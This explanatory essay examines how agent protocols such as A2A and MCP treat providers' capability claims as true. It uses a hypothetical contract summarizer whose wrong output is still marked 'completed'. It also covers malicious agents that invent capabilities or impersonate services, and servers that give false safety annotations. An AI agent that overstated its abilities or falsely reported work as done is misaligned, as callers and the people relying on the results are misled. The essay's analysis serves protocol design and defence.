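# Honesty assumptions in agent communication protocols, and what happens when agents misreport their capabilities

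## How do software agents find each other and hand over work?

A software agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that accepts a task and acts on its own to complete it. Agents increasingly pass parts of their work to other agents. The agent that looks for help and hands over a task is the caller. The agent that offers a capability and receives the task is the provider, and "provider" also refers to the company or person who runs that agent. Caller and provider often come from different developers, and neither can inspect the other's internal workings. Agent communication protocols give them a common format for requests and replies, and give the caller a way to learn what the provider can do.

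Each provider publishes its own capability claim, a short description of the work it can take on, and callers choose among providers by reading these claims. The protocols specify the format of a claim but leave its accuracy to the provider. A caller that acts on a claim without testing it makes an honesty assumption, which means it treats the claim as true, complete and current. This assumption can be wrong even when nobody intends to mislead, for instance when a provider's developer overestimates the model behind it.

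One of the two widely used protocols, Agent2Agent (A2A), connects agents to other agents. Google launched it in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects. The first stable version, v1.0, came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the body within the Linux Foundation that now governs the protocol. The Linux Foundation's press release *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that more than 150 organizations support A2A and that Google, Microsoft and Amazon's AWS have built it into their platforms. The count is the Linux Foundation's own, and supporting a standard takes less effort than using it. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million domains and found only 310 published A2A descriptions. Such a scan misses agents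 that companies keep on their internal networks, so it is a poor measure of total use, but delegation between strangers still looks rare.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, connects an agent to tools, such as a database query or a weather service. A tool returns an output when called with set inputs, while an A2A provider takes a task in ordinary language, may ask questions, and may work on it for a long time. The distinction is not sharp, because a developer can put a language model behind an MCP tool.

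### Finding a provider

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) describes a planning agent that has to assemble a contract review. The planner runs on a capable model and has a budget, but it splits up the job and looks for other agents to help. One task is summarizing the indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract promises to cover the other party's losses. Mittal invented the example to illustrate an argument, and the paper reports no experiments, but a real caller goes through the same steps.

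The planner first needs an address. The project's guide for developers, the A2A Protocol's *Agent Discovery in A2A*, sets out three ways to get one:

- **A fixed path.** If the planner knows a provider's internet domain, it can request the file `/.well-known/agent-card.json` there.
- **A registry.** This is a directory in which callers look up providers by capability, for example by searching for a skill or a keyword.
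- **Configuration.** A developer writes the address into the planner's settings in advance.

According to the IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft document on internet standards, an agent may look for other agents by reading a fixed address at startup or by querying a directory when a need arises during the task.

These routes differ in how much anyone has vetted the provider before the planner finds it. A developer who types in an address has presumably picked the provider on purpose. A registry may have a curator who keeps bad entries out, but each registry sets its own standards, and A2A does not even standardize how a caller queries one. Ghumare's guide for developers, *A2A v1.0* (2026), lists a standard registry among the things the protocol does not provide. Mittal's planner finds its helper in a registry.

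### The agent card and the tool description

What the planner retrieves is an agent card, the file in which an A2A provider publishes its identity, address and skills. The file is in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values so that programs can parse it. Here is an invented card for the clause summarizer, with a placeholder where the web address would go:

```json
{
  "name": "Clause Summary Agent",
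  "description": "Reads commercial contracts and explains clauses in plain English.",
  "version": "2.1.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "(address of the provider's server)",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false },
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain", "application/pdf"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
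  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "indemnification-summary",
      "name": "Summarize indemnification clauses",
      "description": "Finds the indemnification clauses and states who covers whose losses.",
      "tags": ["contracts", "legal", "summary"]
    }
  ]
}
```

A2A v1.0 defines 14 fields for a card, and this example shows the eight required ones. The six optional fields name the organization behind the agent (`provider`), link to documentation and an icon, specify how a caller must log in (two fields), and hold signatures that a provider can use to show that nobody has altered the card.

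A program can check some of this, but the rest is prose. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* advises software to reject any message that lacks a required field, and a required list must have at least one entry. The caller will discover other mistakes as soon as it tries to connect.

| Required field | What software can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| `supportedInterfaces` | Whether a server answers at the address in the listed format | Who or what does the work behind the address |
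| `capabilities` | Whether optional features such as streaming work | Anything about skill: the field covers only features of the connection |
| `defaultInputModes`, `defaultOutputModes` | Whether the provider takes and returns the listed file types | Whether the contents of a returned file are right |
| `version` | Whether the field is there | Whether the number changes when the agent does |
| `name`, `description` | Whether the text is there | Whether the text is accurate |
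| `skills` | Whether each entry has an ID, a name, a description and tags | Whether the provider can do what the entry describes |

The name `capabilities` can mislead newcomers, because it covers matters such as whether the provider can stream partial results as it works, not what the agent is good at. If a card does not declare streaming and a caller asks for it anyway, the protocol requires the provider to return an error, but it has no such rule for skills.

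Guirao Aguilera and colleagues count four of the 14 fields as natural language for a model to read: `name`, `description`, `skills` and `provider`. The choice of a provider depends mostly on `skills`. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data types, calls skills "largely a descriptive concept" and describes them as behaviors that the agent is "likely to succeed at". The protocol has no standard field for stating how likely the agent is to succeed.

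MCP has a smaller counterpart, the tool description, which is the text and input format that an MCP server (the program that offers the tools) uses to describe a tool to a model. An agent's software sends the server a `tools/list` request and gets back a list of definitions. Model Context Protocol (2026), the July 2026 revision of the specification, gives the example of a tool named `get_weather` with a line of English about fetching current weather. Besides the name and description, a definition has an input schema, which formally specifies the inputs the tool expects and their types. In Model Context Protocol (2025), the model selects a tool from the list, and the agent's software then makes the call. A program can check a call against the schema and catch a missing city name, but it has nothing to check the description against.

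### Choosing, sending and using the result

Once the planner's software has parsed one or more cards, it places their free text in the model's context window, the text a language model has before it when it produces its next output. The model then works out which provider suits the job. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that no human reviews this step.

A model does this job because A2A has no shared vocabulary of skills. One provider may write "summarize indemnification clauses" and another "contract questions answered", and no rule determines whether either entry covers the planner's task. Ghumare notes that developers can either maintain their own table of which jobs go to which agents or let a model do the matching. A table works for a dozen familiar providers, but for a registry of unfamiliar ones the matching falls to the model, which relies on the wording of the cards.

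After picking a provider, the planner sends a message to the address on the card. The message has an ID and one or more parts, each containing text, a file or structured data. Here, the parts would be an instruction and the contract. The provider can answer a simple request directly, but for longer work it creates a task with its own ID and a state that changes as the work goes on: submitted, working, and finally completed, failed, canceled or rejected. It can pause the task to request permission or more information. By default, the planner's call waits until the task ends or pauses, but the planner can request an immediate reply and check on the task later.

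The provider returns its output as an artifact, A2A's term for whatever a task produces. In a worked example in the A2A Protocol specification, a caller asks about today's weather and receives a task in the state "completed" with one artifact, a sentence forecasting sun and a high of 75°F. The specification defines "completed" as finished successfully, but the provider sets the state, and nobody else has looked at the answer by then. A provider that decides not to do a task can use the state "rejected". An agent can therefore properly decline a job that is beyond its abilities, but only if it recognizes that it is.

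A2A deliberately does not cover what an agent does between receiving a request and replying. In the Agentic AI Foundation's example, a planner asks a vendor's agent it has never dealt with for a driving route, and A2A does not describe what the vendor's agent calls inside its own process. Companies can thus offer an agent without revealing how it works, and agents built with different software can still cooperate. However, a caller cannot look up which model did the work or how carefully it was done.

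### The wrong summary

In Mittal's story, the provider's card lists the right skill. Within seconds of taking the job, the provider returns a readable summary, which the planner copies into the finished review without checking it. The summary is wrong because the provider runs on a smaller, cheaper model that writes fluent legal prose but doesn't reliably keep track of which party indemnifies which.

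Suppose the contract obliges a software supplier to cover its customer's losses from patent suits, but the summary says the reverse. The customer's lawyers now believe their client carries a risk that the supplier actually carries. Every check the protocol allows has passed: the card had all its fields, the server answered, the reply was plain text as promised, and the task was marked as completed. Mittal stresses that the planner had no exception, timeout or malformed response to react to.

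The provider does summarize indemnification clauses, so it is hard to call the card a lie, either. But its summaries are wrong more often than a caller would like, and a list of skills has no way to express that. In Mittal's notation, provider i has a true reliability r_i, the probability that its result is correct for a given class of task. It also publishes a claim a_i, and the caller sees a_i but not r_i. According to Mittal, a_i amounts to a single bit in today's protocols, indicating whether the skill is on the list.

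Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one provider summarizes indemnification clauses correctly with probability r_1 = 0.95 and another with probability r_2 = 0.60. Both list the skill, so a_1 = a_2 = 1. If their descriptions read equally well, the planner can do no better than choose at random, and its chance of getting a correct summary is (0.95 + 0.60) / 2, or about 78%. If it could see r_1 and r_2, it would choose the first provider and have a 95% chance.

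In practice, reliability depends on the input, so Mittal also writes it as r_i(x), where x stands for features such as a document's length or subject. A provider that is right 95% of the time on two-page agreements may do much worse on eighty-page ones, so a single r_i is meaningful only for a specified class of task. Also, a_i can carry more than one bit of information, because a card has room for free text. A provider can write "94.7% accuracy" there, which Guirao Aguilera and colleagues give as an example of wording that sways a caller's ranking. But the provider supplies that figure itself, and the protocol does nothing to tie it to r_i.

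The planner sees the results, and it could estimate r_i by keeping count if it could tell good summaries from bad ones. But to tell them apart, it would have to read the indemnification clauses itself, which is the work it was trying to hand over.

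## What do agent protocols assume about the truth of a capability claim?

The planner treated the clause summarizer's card as true, although no rule in A2A required it to. An honesty assumption can come from the meaning of a message, the limits of the format, or what the caller does with the claim, and the protocols are not equally responsible for all three. Mittal is therefore only partly right to blame the protocols, which in Mittal's account still treat an advertised capability as a fixed and truthful fact, a habit left over from "a friendlier era of distributed computing".

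### The meaning of a message

Researchers worked on delegation between programs long before language models existed. In *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980), Reid Smith described a network of computers that share out a problem by bidding for parts of it. A node with a task to delegate broadcasts an announcement containing a brief description of the task, the requirements for bidding, the information a bid should include and a deadline. Every other node compares the announcement with its own abilities and may bid if it qualifies. The bid includes a short statement of the node's relevant capabilities. The first node then ranks the bids and awards the task.

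Smith's running example is a network of sensors that monitors vehicle traffic. A node that needs signals from a certain area asks bidders for their positions and sensor types. The protocol has no message for challenging the answers, and the network hardly needs one, because the nodes all work on a shared problem, so none gains by lying, and a node can know its own position and sensors more or less exactly. An agent that summarizes contracts can't look up its own reliability in the same way. Bidders also respond to a particular task announcement and can take its details into account, whereas a provider writes its agent card before seeing any task.

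The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), from a US government research program in the early 1990s, had a message type just for capability claims. An agent sends `advertise`, usually to a go-between that matches requests to agents, with a sample of the kind of message it handles. Under Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin's *A Proposal for a New KQML Specification* (1997), the sender announces that it can and will process messages like the sample. This is a stronger claim than a skill on an agent card, because it covers willingness as well as ability. But it is only a claim about processing, and an agent can process a request and still return a wrong answer.

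The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body that began work in 1996, gave each type of message a formal definition. Under the *FIPA Communicative Act Library Specification* (2002), an agent i may inform an agent j of a statement φ only if this condition holds:

B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)

Here B_i φ means that i believes φ, Bif_j φ means that j believes either φ or its opposite, and Uif_j φ means that j leans one way without being sure. The full condition means that i believes φ and does not believe that j already has a view on it. The message is intended to make j believe φ too, which is written B_j φ.

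Suppose φ is "I can summarize indemnification clauses." The formula requires the sender to be sincere, but not correct, so a provider that overestimates its abilities can inform the planner of φ without breaking any rule. Mittal similarly describes overclaiming (claiming a capability or reliability that the provider lacks) as an agent faithfully reporting a wrong belief about itself. Full compliance with FIPA's rule would therefore not have saved the contract review. FIPA also did not oblige the receiver, j, to believe the message. Whether j believes φ depends on how far j trusts the sincerity and reliability of the sender, i.

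The *FIPA Agent Management Specification* (2004) requires a registry, which it calls a directory facilitator, to strive to keep an accurate, complete and timely list of agents. But the specification also states that the directory cannot guarantee that the information agents register is valid or accurate. Registering a service does not commit an agent to performing it, and the agent may refuse a request.

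Mittal writes that the tradition of the Contract Net and FIPA largely assumed cooperative agents whose advertised competence was truthful and stable. That describes Smith's sensors well. It may also describe how people built systems with FIPA, but the standard itself left the receiver to decide whether to believe a claim.

### Can anyone check a belief?

Munindar Singh objected to definitions of this kind in *Agent Communication Languages: Rethinking the Principles* (1998). A standard is little use if no one can tell who has broken it, and nobody outside an agent can see what it believes. If the summarizer informs the planner of φ and φ turns out to be false, the provider can reply that it believed φ at the time, and the record of messages can't show whether it did.

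Michael Wooldridge's *Semantic Issues in the Verification of Agent Communication Languages* (2000) treats the problem more formally, defining compliance as whether an agent's program satisfies the definition of a message whenever it sends that message. Checking this requires a rule that maps the program's states to beliefs. FIPA's definitions don't supply such a rule for an arbitrary program, so even a tester with the source code might be unable to check compliance. An A2A caller has less to work with, because it doesn't get the source code.

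Singh instead proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. An agent that informs another of φ commits itself to the truth of φ, whatever it believes. If φ is false, the agent has broken its commitment, and anyone who has the message and the facts can see that. A provider that overstates its abilities is therefore in breach even if it believes its claim, which seems right from the perspective of a customer whose lawyers relied on the summary.

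However, the facts can be hard to get. Someone has to establish that the summary is wrong, and a single wrong summary does not refute a claim about reliability. A hypothetical provider with r = 0.95 gets one summary in twenty wrong on average. Three errors in ten summaries would be much more suspicious, because if errors are independent, such a provider does that badly or worse only about 1.2% of the time. A caller that wants to hold a provider to its stated reliability therefore needs a batch of checked results.

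A2A and MCP use neither approach for capability claims. They do not define what a provider must believe when it lists a skill, or what it owes a caller if the claim is false. A guiding principle of the A2A project's 2025 specification is that agents collaborate on the basis of "declared capabilities" and the information they exchange, but the principle does not specify how far a declaration can be trusted. The closest thing to a definition is the phrase in Google Cloud's reference about behaviors the agent is "likely to succeed at". Read literally, this would allow a provider to list a skill that its agent performs successfully only 60% of the time.

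### What the formats have room for

A provider can only be as informative as the format allows. Mittal compares A2A agent cards and MCP tools with function calling, an arrangement in which a developer gives a model a list of functions, each with a name, a description and its inputs, and the model replies with the call it wants the developer's software to make. The comparison covers six kinds of information:

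| Information | A2A agent card | MCP tool | Function calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to call the capability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability: how often the result is correct | No | No | No |
| Context: which inputs make it less reliable | No | No | No |
| Evidence: what test or record supports the claim | No | No | No |
| Freshness: when someone should recheck the claim | No | No | No |
| Trust: a signal of whether to rely on the provider | No | No | No |

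The columns are identical, but the descriptions are written by different people. With function calling, the writer is often the caller's own developer, who can test the function and correct the text. An A2A card usually comes from someone else. The empty fields therefore do less harm in function calling, because the person who relies on the claim is often the person who made it.

The first row also makes A2A look slightly better than it is. An A2A skill has no counterpart to MCP's input schema, only prose and file formats, so a caller has to work out from the text what to put in its request.

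The "No" entries mean that there is no standard field, but a provider can still add its own information. A tool definition in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a slot called `_meta` for extra data under labels the developer chooses, and a provider could put a reliability figure there. But as the MCP maintainers pointed out in a March 2026 blog post, off-the-shelf clients (the programs on the caller's side that connect to servers) won't read a label they don't recognize. The slot is more useful where one organization runs both the client and the server and can build them to use the same label.

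Some standard features look as if they might fill one of the gaps in the table, but they do something narrower:

- **An expiry time.** In the July 2026 revision of MCP, a list of tools comes with a value called `ttlMs`. According to Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, a code reference for that revision, this is a hint about how long a client may keep its copy before fetching a new one. A provider whose accuracy fell last month can send out a fresh copy of the same old description.
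- **A change notice.** A server can notify clients when its list of tools changes. If the developer swaps the model behind a tool and leaves the list alone, there is no change to announce.
- **An output schema.** A tool can publish the form its results will take. The Model Context Protocol specification then requires the server to keep to that form and advises the client to check. A schema can require that a temperature be a number, but 30°C is a number even on a freezing day.
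- **A signature.** A valid signature on an A2A card protects the text of the card, but it is no evidence that the provider does good work.

A one-bit claim creates a problem even in a network where every provider is honest. Of the two summarizers described earlier, the one with a reliability of 0.60 can list the skill and look the same as the one with 0.95, or omit it and get no work of this kind, even from callers who would be happy with a rough draft. It can admit its weakness in the description, but callers have no rule for comparing that admission with a description that doesn't mention reliability. The format therefore assumes not only that providers are honest but also that an agent either has a capability or lacks it. This is roughly true of a weather lookup but not of legal summaries, and an honest provider has no standard way to report how well it performs them.

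Richer formats have existed, such as OWL-S, a formal language from the 2000s for describing online services. Mittal argues that developers never adopted such languages at scale because they demanded too much formality. Extra fields also wouldn't show whether their contents are true, because the second summarizer could enter 0.95 as easily as 0.60.

### MCP's rule on untrusted annotations

A protocol can also specify how callers should treat providers' claims about themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does so for one kind of claim, tool annotations, which are optional labels in a tool's definition that describe how it behaves. The specification requires clients to "consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers", and the July 2026 revision kept this rule. The code reference for that revision calls every annotation a hint that is not guaranteed to describe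 the tool faithfully. It advises clients never to decide whether to use a tool based on hints from untrusted servers.

Apart from a display title, there are four annotations, and each has a default value that applies when the server leaves it out. The blog post by the Model Context Protocol maintainers sets out the defaults and some of the decisions that a client can base on the hints. The last column of this table follows from those decisions:

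| Annotation | Default assumption | What a server can claim instead | What a client might skip if it believed the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes things | It only reads | Asking the user to confirm |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | It only adds | Warning the user |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call may have further effects | Repeating a call is harmless | Care over retrying a failed call |
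| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties | It stays within a closed domain | Checking its output for untrusted content |

The defaults are all pessimistic, so an annotation can change the behavior of a client that follows them only by indicating less risk, and the client shouldn't accept that claim from an untrusted server. A warning from an untrusted server is more believable, but it adds nothing to what the client should already assume. Warnings can still help in practice, because the maintainers found that clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

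This difficulty came up when the maintainers first discussed annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what they could do with it given that they couldn't. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including the title. As a compromise, the specification calls all annotations hints, makes distrust the default, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them based on the information it has about the server.

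The March 2026 post returns to Spahr-Summers's question because developers had filed five proposals for new annotations or similar features. The maintainers say the answer depends on the decision at stake. A title is useful even from an untrusted server, since the worst outcome is a bad label on a screen. A claim that a tool only reads data is riskier, because the client would use it to skip a confirmation, and a server that made the claim falsely could then delete the user's files. In a case of intermediate risk, a company could feed hints into software that enforces the company's rules, such as requiring approval for destructive tools. The maintainers think such software can tolerate some false hints if it compares them with other signals.

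They also propose asking whether any new annotation is a hint or a contract. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, it is a contract, and the guarantee should come from a mechanism that can enforce it. For example, to make sure that a tool can't send private data out, a developer should restrict its network access or run it in a sandbox, a closed environment with limited permissions.

This advice works well for the behavior that annotations describe, but not for reliability. A sandbox can stop a tool from deleting files whatever its annotations claim, but it can't make a legal summary correct. By the maintainers' test, a reliability figure is a contract, because a caller that picks the provider with the highest figure gains nothing if the figures are false. Yet the mechanisms the maintainers recommend for contracts only limit what a tool can do, while the caller is worried that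 the tool will do its job badly.

The rule on annotations also leaves out `description`, a separate field in the tool definition that the model mostly relies on to choose a tool. The introduction to the 2025 revisions of MCP applied the principle more broadly, to descriptions of tool behavior in general, with annotations as an example. But a client can't fully follow this broader principle and still let a model choose among tools. The client can ignore `readOnlyHint` and ask the user to confirm every call, whereas a model that ignored the descriptions would have only names and input formats to go by.

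A trusted server can also be wrong. In the maintainers' discussion, trust mostly concerns whether a server might deceive or harm the user. A company's internal summarizer easily meets that standard, because it sits behind the company's login and nobody there wants to deceive users, but it may still confuse the two parties to an indemnity.

### Who makes the assumption

Mittal calls protocols that accept an advertised capability at face value "faith-based protocols", though the acceptance happens in the software that receives the claim, not in the protocol itself. A2A only delivers the card, and the planner's software determines what happens next. If that software treats the card as true, it is because the developer didn't add a check. FIPA's definitions also left the decision to the receiver, and MCP goes further by warning clients against one kind of claim.

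The protocols also affect what a caller can reasonably do. The empty rows in Mittal's comparison mean that a card contains nothing a careful developer could use to judge its claims. MCP's rule depends on whether a server is trusted, but each client decides which servers to trust, and the Model Context Protocol maintainers report that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust. A user who installs a server has presumably decided that it isn't malicious, but probably hasn't tested how often its answers are right, and the server's list of tools may change after installation.

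As a safeguard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. This protects users who can recognize a bad call, such as a request to delete the wrong folder, but they can't tell from a request to summarize a contract whether the summarizer is any good. The approval prompt is unlikely to help, because according to the maintainers no MCP client shows even the existing annotations when it asks for approval. They also note that developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and prefer to rely on sandboxes.

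When a planner searches a registry in the middle of a task, there may not even be an installation step. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), lists implicit trust among MCP's risks, along with the ability of agents to call new tools on their own while they run. Together, these risks can lead a system to treat a capability claim as true without anyone having consciously decided to trust it. The registry's operator listed the provider, the planner's developer wrote general code for reading cards, and the model picked the description that fitted best. The operator and the developer could each suppose that somebody else had checked whether the summarizer worked as described.

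The planner's developer still had the last chance to intervene, and could have blocked every unfamiliar provider or had a lawyer read the clauses alongside each summary. Either policy would have given up much of the benefit of delegating.

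## Why is assuming honesty a reasonable first step?

A planner that trusts no agent card has to test each provider or do the work itself, and both take time and money. Assuming honesty saves that time and money. It is more reasonable than Mittal's phrase "faith-based protocols" suggests, especially when the caller and the provider belong to the same organization.

### When a free claim is informative

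A skill listing can inform the caller even though the provider pays nothing to post it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't and sends a free message about it. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The paper shows that the message can carry information if the sender and receiver want similar things.

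In a simple version with made-up numbers, a provider knows its own reliability r, while the caller considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The caller chooses how heavily to rely on the provider, a number y between 0 and 1, and wants y = r. The provider wants y = r + b, where b is the extra reliance it would like. Each side's loss is the squared distance between y and the value it wants.

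If b = 0, the provider can report r exactly and the caller can believe it. If b = 0.1, exact reports stop working, because a provider with r = 0.5 would report 0.6 and callers would learn to discount the reports. A vaguer report still works. In the most informative equilibrium (a pattern of behavior from which neither side gains by departing), the provider reveals only whether r is below or above 0.3, and the caller responds with the average of that range, y = 0.15 or y = 0.65. A provider with r = 0.2 would like y = 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully reports the lower range.

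As b shrinks, the provider can credibly report finer ranges. It can report up to seven when b = 0.01, but the caller learns nothing from its reports when b is 0.25 or higher. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that, under certain assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided they settle on the most detailed equilibrium available.

Two agents run by the same company should have a b close to zero, because the company loses when one agent sends work to the wrong one. It may not be exactly zero, because a team whose budget depends on how often others call its agent has a reason to write a flattering card. The model also assumes that the provider knows r, but sharing an owner doesn't give an agent an accurate estimate of its own abilities.

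### A format before evidence

A caller can't use a claim it can't parse, even if the claim is true. Similarly, a test result for indemnification summaries helps only if callers can tell which agent and skill it covers. Developers therefore need to agree on a card format that includes the agent's address and an ID for each skill before anyone can attach proof to a card.

They are still working on that agreement. The web-service directory APIs.io reports in *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* that 421 of the providers it tracked in September 2026 served an agent card, but only 258 of them passed its structural checks. Another 36 cards were at an outdated address that current software doesn't check. The figure of 258 is doubtful because APIs.io seems to have mixed up versions of the protocol. It marks cards down for using `supportedInterfaces`, a field that A2A v1.0 requires. The checks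 also don't test whether a card's claims are true.

The count of 421 covers only the directory's own network, but it is of the same order as the 310 cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues found. Both counts suggest that few agents are open to strangers yet. In a network this small, it is reasonable to make the cards readable first.

### The end-to-end argument

A communication system like A2A is the wrong place to guarantee that a provider's answers are right, for reasons explained in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984). The paper's main example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The network might damage the file, but so might a faulty disk, a bug in the software that moves data around in memory, or a crash halfway through, so even a perfect network would remove only one of these dangers.

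The program therefore has to check the result itself. Computer B reads the finished copy back from its disk, computes a checksum (a short number derived from the file's contents) and sends it to A. If this doesn't match the original's checksum, the program starts again. A better network then reduces retries but doesn't affect whether the final copy is correct.

Some programmers at MIT assumed that transmission was reliable because their network verified data on each hop between gateways. But one gateway was swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million while it copied data internally, where nothing checked for errors. The swaps corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare the files with old listings by hand.

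Delivery receipts have a similar weakness. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, confirmed every message it delivered, but applications had little use for this because it didn't show whether the other computer had acted on the message. A2A's "completed" status is more useful, since the provider reports that it has finished. But the planner in the contract review needed to know whether the summary was right, and a provider that confuses the two parties will still report "completed" in good faith.

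Mittal applies the argument to agents and concludes that only the endpoints, ultimately the application and the people who own it, have the ground truth. A protocol layer can carry evidence about reliability, but it cannot guarantee correct answers.

This is a good reason for A2A not to guarantee answers, but a weaker reason to leave evidence off the card, because Saltzer and colleagues accept partial help from lower layers when it improves performance. Suppose a caller can recognize a bad summary and try again with an equally reliable provider, and that failures are independent. The caller needs about 1.7 attempts on average if r = 0.60, but only about 1.05 if r = 0.95. Accurate claims would save this caller money, though it would get a correct summary either way.

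A caller that can't recognize a bad summary is in a worse position. The end-to-end argument shows who has to do the checking, but that helps little here because a legal summary has nothing comparable to a file's checksum.

### What happened to OWL-S

Designers of an earlier generation of services tried a much more demanding format. *OWL-S* (Martin, Burstein and colleagues, 2004) proposed a language in which a provider describes a service by its inputs, outputs, preconditions and effects on the world. For a service that sells goods, the precondition is a valid credit card, the inputs are the card's number and expiry date, the output is a receipt, and the effect is a charge to the card. From such a description, a program could work out by logic whether a service fits a request, without interpreting prose.

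OWL-S never became a common way to publish services. Klusch, Kapahnke and colleagues found no authoritative public directory of services described in languages like OWL-S in their survey *Semantic Web Service Search*, from about 2015. They also report on a 2012 contest between programs that matched requests to OWL-S descriptions. The most precise program took 2.3 seconds per query on average, and another of the top three took 18.3 seconds. A third program took an eighth of a second but ranked services less precisely.

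Mittal attributes the failure to the amount of formality OWL-S required. That is plausible, because somebody had to write all those logical definitions, but the evidence is limited. Klusch and colleagues note that researchers had not yet properly compared the benefits of such languages with the extra labor and computing they required. Uschold (2004), writing from Boeing while companies were deciding whether to adopt OWL-S, blamed timing, because most large firms had barely begun to use ordinary web services and needed experience with those first. Both explanations are reasons to start with something simple.

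The extra formality also wouldn't have removed the honesty assumption. An OWL-S provider could publish a quality rating, but Martin and colleagues left it to the requester to verify it. OWL-S also didn't require a service's advertisement to match the description of how it worked. Their extreme example is a service that advertises itself as a travel agent but follows a bookseller's procedure, so it requires ISBNs from people who want to book a trip. That mistake is obvious on first use, unlike an inaccurate summary.

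### Enforcing honesty from outside

Measures outside the protocol can also keep providers honest. A company that hires an accountant doesn't have to rely on the brochure alone, because it has a contract, references and the courts. Two companies whose agents work together can likewise agree on an accuracy target and a penalty for missing it, and neither has to be part of A2A. A caller's developer can also keep an allow-list of approved providers and block all others, or use a curated registry whose operator removes providers that perform badly.

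Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, judge self-declared agent cards suitable for closed marketplaces but not for open networks, where a malicious agent can invent capabilities or impersonate a reputable service. They also describe separately owned registries that share an index, where each owner can ban an organization from its own registry without waiting for the others to agree.

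All of these arrangements depend on somebody noticing bad work. A registry operator can't remove the clause summarizer if no customer discovers which summaries were wrong. An allow-list is only as reliable as the tests used to build it, and a long approval process removes the convenience of finding a provider in the middle of a task.

### The honest case as a baseline for theory

Theorists have their own reason to assume honesty, even if they don't believe agents are honest. If every provider tells the truth and a network still performs badly, the problem is coordination, such as how callers find and compare providers, and better incentives for honesty won't fix it.

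The two summarizers with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.60 are both honest, so the one-bit format alone explains why the planner gets a correct summary about 78% of the time instead of 95%. If a third provider that can't summarize contracts claims that it can, the planner's chance falls to (0.95 + 0.60 + 0) / 3, or about 52%. The false claim causes this further loss of about 26 points. Without the honest case as a baseline, a researcher might blame the whole shortfall on dishonesty.

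Assuming honesty is harmless as long as readers remember that it is only a baseline. A protocol tested only with honest agents may work well in the laboratory but fail once providers earn money by attracting tasks.

### A2A inside one company

The cloud data company Eon comes close to the honest case. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an August 2026 post, an Eon engineer describes Buzz, an assistant that answers questions about a company's cloud systems, sales records and support calls. A root agent receives each question and picks a specialist to answer it. About twenty specialists run within the same service and need no protocol, but Eon moved some outside that service. One holds credentials for live systems that Buzz shouldn't have. Another maintains the company's definitions of terms such as "active customer" and changes on its own schedule.

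Buzz trusts these specialists' descriptions of themselves. Eon's software turns each agent card into a tool that the root agent can call, so the specialist's description determines when it gets a question. The engineer says the card helped the team more than anything else in A2A. Microsoft's *Passing Context Between Agents in Multi-Agent A2A Systems* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which teams split one large agent into specialists that each have their own release schedule.

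Eon chose a shared protocol over private connections because it also wanted to let customers plug in agents their own teams had built. A customer's administrator pastes in an address and login details, Buzz fetches the card, and the next question can go to the new agent. Eon will never see that agent's source code. Eon added a switch that works as a simple allow-list by determining whether the root agent may pick an agent by itself or only when a user asks for it by name.

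The arguments for assuming honesty rest on four conditions, and the two kinds of agent at Eon meet them to different degrees:

| Condition | Why it matters | Eon's own specialists | An agent added by a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known parties | Someone has to answer for a false claim | Eon runs them | Eon knows the customer but can't inspect the agent |
| Shared interests | A free claim is believable only if exaggerating doesn't pay | One company bears the losses | The customer's team built the agent and relies on its answers |
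| Stable systems | A claim that was true last month has to be true today | They change separately, but Eon controls the changes | The customer can change it without telling Eon |
| Checkable results | Someone has to notice when a claim is false | Eon had to add information of its own | Depends on what the agent returns |

Eon had trouble with the last row even among its own agents. A2A didn't carry enough provenance, meaning information about where an answer came from, for a second person to check a figure Buzz reported, so the team wrote an extension to carry it. This supports the argument for settling the format first, since Eon attached evidence to a protocol that already worked. But Eon could do this easily with its own specialists because its engineers could change both ends of the connection. A stranger's agent from a registry might satisfy none of the four conditions.

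### The objection from internet routing

The main objection to assuming honesty is that trust is hard to add later, and a protocol designed for friendly parties tends to stay in use after some parties are no longer friendly. According to Rickard's *The End-to-End Principle in System Design*, David Clark, a co-author of the 1984 paper, wrote a follow-up in 2000 because the internet had gained many users who might not care about one another's interests.

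Internet routing shows how long the repair can take. The internet's tens of thousands of separately run networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), first published in 1989, to tell one another which addresses they can reach. A route announcement is a kind of capability claim, namely that a network can deliver traffic to certain addresses. In the original design, neighboring networks accepted such claims and passed them on.

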